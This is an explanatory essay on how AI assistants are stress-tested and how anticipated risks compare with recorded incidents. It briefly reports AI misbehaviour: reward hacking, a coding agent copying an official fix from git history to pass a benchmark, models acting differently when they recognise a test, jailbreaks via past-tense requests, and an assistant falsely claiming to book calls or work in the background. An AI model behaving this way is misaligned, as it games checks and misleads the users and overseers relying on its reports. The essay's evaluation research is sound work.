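# Anticipated and actual risks in the stress-testing of AI assistants

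## What stress tests assume about real use

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers people or acts for them, for instance by searching the web, writing code or sending email. Before releasing one, a company normally stress-tests it by putting it in difficult, high-stakes or hostile situations to see whether and how it fails. Testers mostly choose these situations from a list of harms they expect, so the tests rest on assumptions about who will use the assistant, what for, and how often.

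OpenAI learned early that such assumptions can be wrong. In June 2020 it began to give outside developers access to its language model GPT-3. Its staff had studied the malicious use of AI since 2018, especially influence operations (organised campaigns of political deception). They designed their first usage rules and detection systems for the dangers they expected, which were misleading political content written with GPT-3 and, later, malware written with Codex, a related model for computer code. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the staff later caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promotions for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of this misuse, and had foreseen other kinds but underestimated how common they would be.

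The same assumptions had shaped at least one safeguard. OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study of long-form writing then showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger, and a length limit does not stop those.

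The models are now many generations old. OpenAI could also describe only the people it caught, and a competent propagandist presumably works harder at staying hidden than a seller of miracle pills. Its account is therefore weak evidence that influence operations were rare. It is much better evidence that a list drawn up by people who knew the subject well could leave out things that turned up within two years.

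### From a feared harm to a score

Political disinformation was an *anticipated risk* of GPT-3, meaning a harm that developers or researchers expected and wrote down before anyone observed it. Medical spam became an *observed risk*, meaning one that someone has seen in live use, in a trial with people or in a realistic simulation. A risk can be both anticipated and observed. The spam was also a case of *misuse*, where a user deliberately causes harm with the assistant's help. *Misbehaviour* is an undesired act or answer by the assistant itself, whatever the user intended.

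A hypothetical example shows how testers turn an anticipated risk into a number. A pharmacy chain builds an assistant that answers customers' questions about orders, opening hours and medicines. Its staff write down that they fear the assistant will tell a customer two medicines are safe together when they are not. A tester turns this into a prompt from an imaginary customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin, has a sore knee, and wants to know, yes or no, whether ibuprofen is fine. (It isn't, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding.) The tester includes the demand for a yes or no to put pressure on the assistant.

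A *grader*, who may be a person or another model, then decides whether the assistant's answer shows a given failure. Under the grader's written rule, an answer fails if it states or implies that the combination is safe, and passes if it warns of bleeding and sends the customer to a pharmacist. The testers write 200 prompts of this sort. The grader fails 12 answers, so the assistant scores 94% safe, or a failure rate of 6%.

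OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company tested that model. A language model graded the answers against company policy and produced a score named "not_unsafe". On a set of prompts that wrapped requests about non-violent crime in known jailbreaks, which are wordings people have devised to get round a model's refusals, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995 and its predecessor, o3, scored 0.985. Graders make mistakes too. When OpenAI had humans check a different grader, which looked for factual errors, the two agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI kept that grader because a manual look at the disagreements suggested that it tended to catch more errors than the humans did.

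A stress-test score depends on the model, the prompts and the grader. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester who changes the scoring rule or the way of choosing prompts will get a different harm rate from the same model.

*Red teaming* is stress-testing in which people or programs actively try to make the assistant fail. If the pharmacy's assistant refused to answer, a red teamer might claim to be a nurse, switch to Welsh, or ask about the two drugs in separate messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes this freedom to adapt as a key advantage over fixed sets of questions. But the result depends heavily on the team's members and instructions, the number of rounds they get, and the tools the model can use.

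### Is it possible, and how often?

Testers want to learn whether a severe failure can happen at all, and how often failures will happen once the assistant is in use. The second goal requires estimating *prevalence*, the share of conversations or turns in which a given failure occurs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls these goals "intertwined". At OpenAI, whose practice the paper describes from the inside, the same body of tests has generally served both goals, though they require quite different evidence.

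One reproducible example is enough to show that a failure is possible. The pharmacy's assistant need only approve warfarin with ibuprofen once, under any wording. But a run without failures is a much poorer guide to whether a model can fail. Kaur argues that when a failure is rare, such a run provides almost no evidence either way, because a model that can fail is nearly as likely to produce it as one that cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have little access or few resources.

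Estimating how common a failure is requires a sample that resembles real use, so a search for failures is the wrong method. Software engineers have long distinguished these two kinds of testing. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) reports that Frankl and colleagues named them *debug testing*, which aims to find as many faults as possible, and *operational testing*, which concentrates on the faults that users will meet most often. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares them to driving practice and the driving examination. An instructor makes the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, while an examiner follows a set protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving. The number of stalls in an hour of hill starts is a poor predictor of how often the learner will stall on the way to work.

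The number of faults found in a system can be a very poor guide to how often it will fail. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

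Rare faults can still be worth looking for. The arithmetic counts every failure as equally bad, but one wrong answer about warfarin can matter more than a thousand wrong answers about opening hours. There are also practical reasons to look for them, since some systems must be highly reliable and testers often lack precise figures on how people will use a product.

### The operational profile

In software reliability engineering, an *operational profile* is a complete list of the operations a system performs, with the probability of each. The idea dates to a 1987 book by John Musa and two colleagues, and Musa developed it in a 1993 article. Musa (1996) wrote in *The Operational Profile* that the purpose was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that measured reliability would reflect that realism.

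Musa illustrated the method in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* with a call-forwarding service adapted from a real project at AT&T. The testers had 500 test cases to allocate, and 85 of them (17%) went to processing fax calls. When the tests ran, their frequencies mostly followed use, with adjustments for critical operations.

Written as a formula, the failure rate that users experience is

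$$R = \sum_i p_i f_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of real use that consists of requests of kind $i$, and $f_i$ is the probability that the assistant fails on a request of that kind. A stress test keeps something like the $f_i$ and replaces the $p_i$ with shares of the testers' own choosing.

All 200 prompts in the pharmacy's test were about dangerous combinations of medicines. If only one in 500 real conversations is about such a combination, the 6% failure rate produces 12 failures per 100,000 conversations (0.002 × 0.06). If a fifth of customers ask about opening hours and the assistant gets these wrong 1% of the time, that adds 200 failures per 100,000. None of these are included in the test score. The figure of 12 is also uncertain, because it assumes that customers ask as the testers did. Real customers may press less hard for a yes or a no, which would lower the rate. They may also misspell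 the drug, or have mentioned the warfarin ten messages earlier, which could raise it.

The mix of requests can affect an assistant's accuracy as much as the choice of model. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. By simple weighting, a user whose questions are nine-tenths of the easier kind could expect about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix could expect about 59%.

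Musa thought occurrence rates were usually not hard to get, since a company could take them from the previous release or its own business case. This is only partly true for assistants. A call-forwarding service has a short list of operations, while people use a general assistant for a huge range of purposes and in many languages, and its answers may depend on everything said earlier in the conversation. The nearest equivalent to Musa's records is *production traffic*, the conversations and tasks real users bring to a released assistant. A method called deployment simulation replays the openings of such conversations with an unreleased model.

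Stress tests are deliberately skewed toward difficult cases, which does not make them defective. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's main content-safety tests were "deliberately created to be difficult", around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and their error rates do not represent average production traffic. Reading such a failure rate as a forecast is a mistake, but an easy one to make when results are given as percentages. Red teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about weak points, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes, but testers increasingly use it to produce attack success rates, the share of attacks that work.

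A skewed test can still be good for comparing two versions of a model. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with a fixed set of messages that could provoke it. The score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. Early measurements on real traffic showed a fairly similar drop in the prevalence of sycophancy, 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. But this is one behaviour in one release, measured on messages that resembled production traffic, and the 0.145 score is not the share of GPT-4o's answers that were sycophantic.

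*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that testers examine representative conditions first and then deliberately probe the boundaries, where failures become more likely or more severe.

### Five ways a test can part from reality

Kaur names three conditions for inferring real behaviour from a test: enough trials, inputs that represent real use, and good performance that extends beyond the prompts tested. A test can differ from real use in several ways that need different remedies, so it helps anyone repairing a test to divide the problem more finely.

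The list of anticipated risks may be incomplete. GPT-5.1 showed a new form of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task), nicknamed "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues later found that they could have caught it before release by auditing replayed conversations. Missing such a risk is a failure of *coverage*, meaning how much of the range of real situations and failures a set of tests reaches.

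Even when a stress test targets the right risk, its inputs may be unrepresentative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who bypassed models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In 2022, OpenAI complained more broadly about the public datasets then available, some of which used multiple-choice questions or prompts that differed in style from those in real use.

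Even a well-chosen opening message does little to make a test realistic if whoever replies to the assistant doesn't react as a person would. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, classed a test of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to run influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because it used simulated people as the targets.

The test setting may also differ from the released product. OpenAI ran its difficult content-safety tests on GPT-6 Astra without the product's system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour, so a failure in those tests would not necessarily reach customers. Artificial tests can also miss failures that would occur in real use, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

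Finally, the sample may be too small. Williams and colleagues counted 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns of GPT-5.4's production traffic. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 turns would have about a 70% chance of containing none. More of the same testing can fix this mismatch but not the others. Another 10,000 warfarin prompts would give the pharmacy a very precise figure for warfarin, but they wouldn't reveal that its assistant gives out the wrong opening hours.

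## Comparing the risks on the list with the harms on record

A company can check its list of anticipated risks for gaps by comparing it with recorded harms. These harms are usually recorded as *incidents*, which are reported events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A tester must sort the risks and the harms using the same taxonomy (a fixed set of categories), so that "gives a wrong dose" on the list and "chatbot misled patient" in the news fall into the same category. The tester then calculates what share of the risks and what share of the harms fall into each category, and puts a confidence interval around each difference to see how much of it could be due to chance. Finally, the tester weights the results by severity, since a category with few incidents may still contain the worst ones.

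### Developers, researchers and the news

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) followed this procedure up to the weighting. It took the developers' view from model cards, the short documents that accompany models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In July 2024 the site held 461,181 model cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. In 52,983 of those sections, the developer had left only the template text that asks for details of the risks. The 9,668 cards with real content contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

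The researchers' view came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then listed 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. It has since grown to over 1,600 risks, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). The recorded harms came from the AI Incident Database, a collection of mostly news reports that contributors submit and volunteers edit. It held 869 incidents in January 2025. Human coders had already sorted the researchers' risks into the repository's seven categories, and GPT-4o sorted the model-card risks and the incidents into the same categories.

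| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| System failures and limited capability | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
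| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

Developers gave 82% of their attention to bias and technical failure. These problems did occur, but they account for only 51% of the incidents. Researchers spread their attention more widely, and socioeconomic harm and overreliance made up a far larger share of it than of the incidents. Rao and colleagues regard this emphasis as foresight, because such harms build up slowly and seldom make the news.

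Rao and colleagues also conclude that both groups overlook malicious use. This is hard to dispute for developers, since malicious use makes up 4% of their risks but 22% of the harms on record. For researchers the gap is only six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly two to nine points based on the counts, which allows for chance but not for coding mistakes. When Rao and colleagues checked GPT-4o against the human coders on the researchers' risks, the two agreed on 83%, and GPT-4o put 32 risks under malicious use that the humans put elsewhere. Counting those 32 as malicious use would raise the researchers' share to 20%, and chance could then explain the rest of the gap. This is the extreme case, since GPT-4o presumably moved some risks out of the category as well.

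The evidence of a gap is much stronger for fraud. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 14.7% of incidents, 4.6% of the risks researchers identified and 2.4% of those developers identified. Other kinds of malicious use make up 8% of incidents and 12% of researchers' risks, so researchers had thought a lot about malicious use, but mostly about kinds other than fraud. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, for instance, make up 5.0% of their risks and 0.9% of incidents. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-3. It prepared for propagandists, but people selling dubious medical products also used the model.

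The developers' column draws on risk sections from Hugging Face, 96% of which were exact copies of other sections, and the comparison counts every copy. Rao and colleagues kept the copies because the repository and the database also contain repeats, but this means the 44.5% for bias partly measures how often people copied a card that mentions bias. The cards also don't show what is on the internal lists of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

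The shares also depend on the taxonomy. Rao and colleagues sorted the same 37,401 mentions again using a taxonomy from Google DeepMind, which has no category for technical failures. Many mentions of technical failures then fell under "representation and toxicity", whose share rose to 62%.

### Narrowing the record to chatbots

The 869 incidents involve AI of every kind, so some have little bearing on testing a chatbot. In one, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray. The mix of incidents is also changing. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports, the share involving fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share from lack of capability fell. Video, voice and image generators now account for about half of reported incidents.

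*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video, drawn from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. Two of the researchers read every report and noted who was harmed, how, and which failures contributed. They could record several failures for one incident.

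Problems with how people used the system contributed to 301 of the incidents (60%), including 198 that involved malicious use. Many of those 198 involved deepfakes, such as faked voices of company executives or sexual images of people made without their consent. Failures in development contributed to 118 incidents, including 56 with hallucination, where a system states falsehoods as fact. Design failures contributed to 112, mostly because of how companies had collected their data, and failures at release contributed to nine.

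Most of the incidents hurt people who had not used the system. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. That is plausible for deepfakes, but the difference could also come from the coding method, since the earlier study used language models to code the incidents and Li and colleagues used people.

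Testers can easily forget third parties, because a test conversation has only two participants. Suppose a man poses as his former wife and asks the pharmacy's assistant which medicines she collected last month. A polite and accurate answer would satisfy him, and a grader told to check only whether the answer harmed the user would pass it.

Li and colleagues recorded "unanticipated use", meaning a plausible use that the developer had failed to foresee, in only six incidents. The coders worked from public reports, and news stories rarely cover what a developer had expected, so the low count does not show that developers foresee nearly everything. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had come to harm, the coders assumed the worst case, as with a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down.

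In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, narrowed the record much further. From over 700 incidents, they kept 68 text conversations in which the assistant had harmed, or could have harmed, the organisation that deployed it, and for which enough of the exchange was public to study. In one, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. Misinformation was the largest category at 33%, and failures to protect vulnerable people made up 5%. Flaws in the model caused 76% of the incidents and deliberate abuse 15%. In 12% of the incidents, the organisation shut the assistant down.

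Malicious use or abuse accounts for 22% of incidents in one study, plays a part in 40% in a second and causes 15% in a third, although all three draw on the AI Incident Database. Rules for inclusion explain much of the difference. A scammer who gets an assistant to draft a phishing email doesn't publish the conversation, and the victim is not the company that runs the assistant, so the case cannot appear in *RealHarm*. A pharmacy chain with a customer-service bot would probably still learn more from the 68 conversations in *RealHarm* than from hundreds of deepfakes, but a company that sells a general assistant with a voice generator should worry about the deepfakes.

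Le Jeune and colleagues also used their conversations to test guardrails, filters that check messages to or from an assistant. They ran ten guardrail and moderation systems on the 68 conversations and on 68 copies with the assistant's answers corrected. OpenAI's moderation service caught 8 of the bad conversations and flagged none of the corrected ones. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught 33, with one false alarm. LLM Guard caught 52, the most of the ten, but also flagged 35 of the corrected conversations.

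General-purpose models did better when Le Jeune and colleagues asked them to act as moderators. GPT-4o caught 61 with five false alarms, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 60 with three. But they had a considerable advantage because their instructions described the *RealHarm* categories, which come from these same incidents. The ordinary filters were built for other lists of risks, and most could not follow a whole conversation. A filter made to catch hate speech, for example, cannot detect that an airline's chatbot has invented a discount. The products date from early 2025, so the exact counts are a poor guide to today's filters, but the test shows that gaps in a list of risks can recur in safeguards as well as in tests.

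### Dividing 1,000 tests

Suppose a company can afford 1,000 stress tests and wants to spread them over the seven categories. If $s_i$ is the share of category $i$ and $w_i$ its severity, the number of tests for that category is

$$n_i = 1000 \times \frac{s_i w_i}{\sum_j s_j w_j}$$

If every category has the same severity, each gets tests in proportion to its share. The table uses the counts from Rao and colleagues. The severities are invented, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) like that of the MIT AI Incident Tracker.

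| Category | Tests by developers' shares | Tests by incident shares | Assumed severity | Tests by incident share × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 445 | 275 | 2 | 186 |
| System failures and limited capability | 373 | 239 | 3 | 242 |
| Misinformation | 102 | 129 | 3 | 130 |
| Malicious use | 40 | 224 | 4 | 303 |
| Privacy and security | 29 | 82 | 3 | 83 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 6 | 15 | 4 | 20 |
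| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 5 | 36 | 3 | 36 |

A company that followed the developers' priorities would run 40 tests for malicious use. If it based its tests on the incidents instead, it would run 224. Weighting the incidents by severity raises that number to 303, while the number of tests for discrimination and toxic content falls from 445 to 186.

The severity ratings are the weakest part of the calculation. In *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Incident Tracker, 2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of ten incidents, using the same instructions. Their agreement was 0.31, on a measure where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such a small trial gives only a rough figure, but it hardly supports treating one person's rating as a measurement.

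Reviewers who agreed on every rating would still have to decide how much harm each number represents. In the table, a 4 counts as twice as bad as a 2. If each step on the scale instead meant ten times as much harm, the same ratings would assign 772 of the 1,000 tests to malicious use and nine to discrimination and toxic content. Changing the scale this way affects the allocation more than replacing the developers' shares with the incidents' shares does.

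Rating whole categories is crude because malicious use, for example, includes both a fake celebrity advertisement for a supplement and the extortion of a teenager. According to the AI Incident Database, the MIT categories describe types of risk and do not record deaths or financial loss, so the people classifying its incidents added a separate severity scale. A company with enough time would do better to rate each incident and add up the ratings.

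### What goes into an incident count

All of this takes the incident shares at face value. Let $p_i$ be the share of requests of kind $i$, as in the operational profile, and let $f_i$ now be the probability that such a request leads to harm. The number of incidents on record is then roughly

$$C_i = N \, p_i \, f_i \, r_i$$

where $N$ is the total number of requests and $r_i$ is the probability that someone reports the harm and an editor records it. A tester would like to know $p_i f_i$, how often use leads to harm of each kind, but can see only $C_i$. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make the same point in words: raw counts mix up how much people use AI, how often it harms them and how readily anyone reports it.

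Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a series of filters. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass the record on. The database's contributors or software then have to pick it up, and it has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Suppose, for illustration, that a spectacular chatbot blunder has a 90% chance of getting through each of these six filters and a slow, private harm has a 30% chance. Then 53% of the blunders would reach the database, but only 0.07% of the slow harms. If the two kinds of harm were equally common, the database would hold about 700 times as many of the blunders. The percentages are invented, but there is little doubt about the direction of the bias. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favour sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English-speaking victims over slow and diffuse ones, such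 as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where no journalist is investigating.

A small group of people also does much of the collecting. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents.

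The counts have grown quickly since Rao and colleagues took their 869 incidents from the database. By March 2026 it held 1,366, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues later counted 1,460, and MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* now gives 1,600. An OECD monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

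Much of the difference between the two databases comes from how they count incidents. The OECD's software gathers news stories and may treat two articles about the same event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD database for cases in the United States where a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

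Growing incident counts are a poor measure of danger unless one knows how much use has grown. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incident reports had risen 50% year over year. The rise could have come from more harm per use, more use, or more attention from journalists. The denominator, the number of occasions on which harm could have happened, is usually missing.

### What providers can see

The companies that run assistants have some of the missing denominators. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by the end of 2025, so 0.15% would be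 about 1.3 million people a week. In the AI Incident Database, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for all of 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm.

These figures measure different things. A person who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may get a good answer that helps, so the 1.3 million are people whom a bad answer could harm, and nobody knows how many were harmed. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially, because these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can have a large effect on the numbers. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, a tester who relied on the 12 entries would greatly underestimate how often people in crisis talk to an assistant.

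OpenAI's standard release tests already covered suicide and self-harm. In the same post, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies. The announcement came almost three years after ChatGPT's launch and half a year after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for sycophancy.

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to separate harm from exposure. They estimated that conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the assistant responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm rose by two-thirds, even though the share of conversations with bad responses fell from 60% to 33%.

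The absolute numbers are probably too high, because Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations, which are deliberately harder than ordinary ones. They also assumed that users of other assistants behave like ChatGPT's. The downward trend in harm per conversation is more believable, if responses in ordinary conversations improved along with those in difficult ones. After allowing for their own uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell at only 59%.

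Providers also publish reports on the misuse they catch. Anthropic's November 2025 report described what the company called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Google's threat intelligence group published a report in May 2026 on attackers who use AI to exploit software vulnerabilities and gain initial access to systems. Such reports are valuable for listing risks, since a provider may notice an attempt that no victim would ever report, but they are much less useful for estimating rates. Mengesha and colleagues cite both reports but could not say whether harm from AI-aided cyberattacks was rising or falling relative to exposure. They note that attackers don't declare themselves and that failed attacks go unreported.

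*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) looks beyond the newspapers and the companies to commentary on social media, on the grounds that research on AI harms tends to lag behind the release of new systems. This commentary may include complaints too minor for journalists to report, though presumably they come from people who are inclined to complain in public.

### Severe risks with few or no incidents

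Of the 967 risks researchers listed, 7.5% concern AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, compared with three of the 869 recorded incidents (0.3%). A company that allocated 1,000 tests in proportion to recorded incidents would assign three to this risk and nine to cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. A risk with no recorded incidents would get no tests, even if the company also multiplied each risk's share by its severity.

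A feared harm can be missing from the record because somebody prevented it. If nobody has ever stolen morphine from a pharmacy, the lock on the cabinet may be the reason, so the clean record would be a poor reason to remove the lock. Incidents likewise measure only the harm that safeguards did not prevent. Stress tests help keep those safeguards working, so a company that stopped testing for a risk because it had produced no incidents might be removing part of what prevented them.

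Or the harm may not have happened yet. Assistants have been in wide use for about four years. A disaster with a 5% chance of happening in any one year has about an 81% chance of not happening in four, so an empty record is likely whether the yearly risk is 5% or zero. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but models have become far more capable over those years, so the early part of the record may be very weak evidence of what today's models could do.

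Other industries partly get round this by collecting near misses, which are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI has no widely adopted system of that kind. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred. California's law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of past harm as an open problem.

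There are reasonable arguments for dropping such risks from the list. A list of things that have never happened could go on forever, and each test for an imaginary harm leaves one fewer for scams, which are common in the record. Le Jeune and colleagues built *RealHarm* partly because they thought theoretical lists might overemphasise some risks and miss others. But they recommend keeping those lists alongside their own data, because companies hide some incidents and people can identify a risk in theory before anyone gets hurt.

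The objection is a good reason to ask what other evidence supports a risk that has no incidents. That evidence could be a near miss, a test in which a model shows it can do the feared thing, or an experiment with people, such as the trial in which novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory with AI's help. A severe risk with such evidence deserves a place on the list. A severe risk can reasonably move down the list if several serious attempts to find such evidence have failed, at least until a more capable model arrives.

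Keeping these risks on the list doesn't require many tests. For most of them, the tester only wants to know whether the failure is possible. Finding one example may take a skilled red team several weeks, but it doesn't take 300 variations on a prompt. If the company in the example set aside 150 of its 1,000 tests for severe risks with few or no incidents, and divided the other 850 by incident share and severity, malicious use would still get 257 tests instead of 303.

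## Searching for failures that nobody listed

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant correctly warns a customer about warfarin and ibuprofen, then adds that it has booked a call with the pharmacist. It has no way to book anything, and the customer waits for the call. The grader checks only whether an answer treats the two medicines as safe together, so this answer passes, and more answers like it would raise the safety score.

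Asking the grader a broader question, such as whether anything in the answer looks wrong, helps only if the grader recognises the failure. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which coding agents must repair known faults in real software. Some agents used the command git log to find the official repair in the project's history, and copied it. Zhong and colleagues showed one of these commands to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether the behaviour was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the cheat and asked again, it flagged the command immediately.

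This was a single command, and the first answer was defensible, since programmers routinely use git log. A grader that also saw the agent paste in the official fix might have done better. But only someone who already knew about the cheat could have written the instruction that worked.

Several search methods avoid this problem by choosing what a person should read based on signs that depend little or not at all on a list of failures.

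### Grouping conversations by content

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described a system that Anthropic built to find out what people were using Claude for. The system takes a large sample of real conversations, a million in one analysis. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done. Software then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups the embeddings into clusters. A model gives each cluster a title and a description, and arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen headings. Analysts can browse the resulting map and colour it by features such as the share of requests Claude refused.

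Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, not counting the analysts' time. It identified the right category for 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known in advance, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio is good at finding abuse that no single conversation reveals. In one cluster, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. After Anthropic released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, staff also ran Clio because they assumed their list of risks was incomplete. They did the same before that year's American elections. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which the rules already banned, so a search for unknown harms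 can turn up mainly known ones.

The clusters can also reveal mistakes in existing graders. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text or wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

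Clio finds patterns that many conversations share, so Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Its privacy protections also discard small clusters, which makes rare cases even harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from summaries like Clio's, gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Anthropic keeps small clusters in its safety investigations and restricts who can see the results.

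Another difficulty for a tester is that conversations on the same topic end up together whether the assistant did well or badly. If the pharmacy's assistant gives some customers the wrong opening hours, those conversations will be mixed with the correct ones in a large, dull cluster about opening hours.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) avoids this by clustering the assistant's harmful responses. The researchers simulated conversations based on real cases of suicide, psychosis and other crises, and GPT-5-mini rated whether each response made the situation worse. They embedded the harmful responses, grouped them into clusters, split those into smaller clusters, and had the model describe what the responses in each had in common. The resulting clusters describe ways to fail rather than topics. But they include only the responses that GPT-5-mini rated as harmful,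 so the method misses any failure the model didn't flag.

### Reading users' reactions

Users often show that something has gone wrong, even if they don't say what. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions. A reasoning model reads past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. Without being told which failures to expect, it looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and considers whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused it. For each problem it finds, it quotes the evidence and explains what went wrong. It can also rate severity from 0 to 7. Models then group the diagnoses into common themes for OpenAI's staff.

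Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, which could have meant either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT did not ask which the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user replied that all their data had gone. A grader that saw only the code would have had trouble detecting the error. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In a third, it ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue. Each message was harmless by itself, so a grader that scored one answer at a time would probably have passed all eight.

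To check the method, Sheahan compared its diagnoses for different models. They matched known differences, such as GPT-5 having a less warm tone than GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 following instructions better than GPT-5. This is reassuring, but a method that finds well-known differences may still miss unknown ones. On a separate set of conversations labeled by human experts, GPT-5 was better than the older models o3 and o1 at finding real problems without raising false alarms. Sheahan gives no cost, but the method requires a capable model to read a very large number of conversations.

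If violations are twice as likely in conversations that turn sour, those conversations are a useful place to look, but most of the failures are elsewhere. Suppose a tenth of all conversations turn sour. They would then contain only about 18% of the conversations with violations (0.2 ÷ 1.1).

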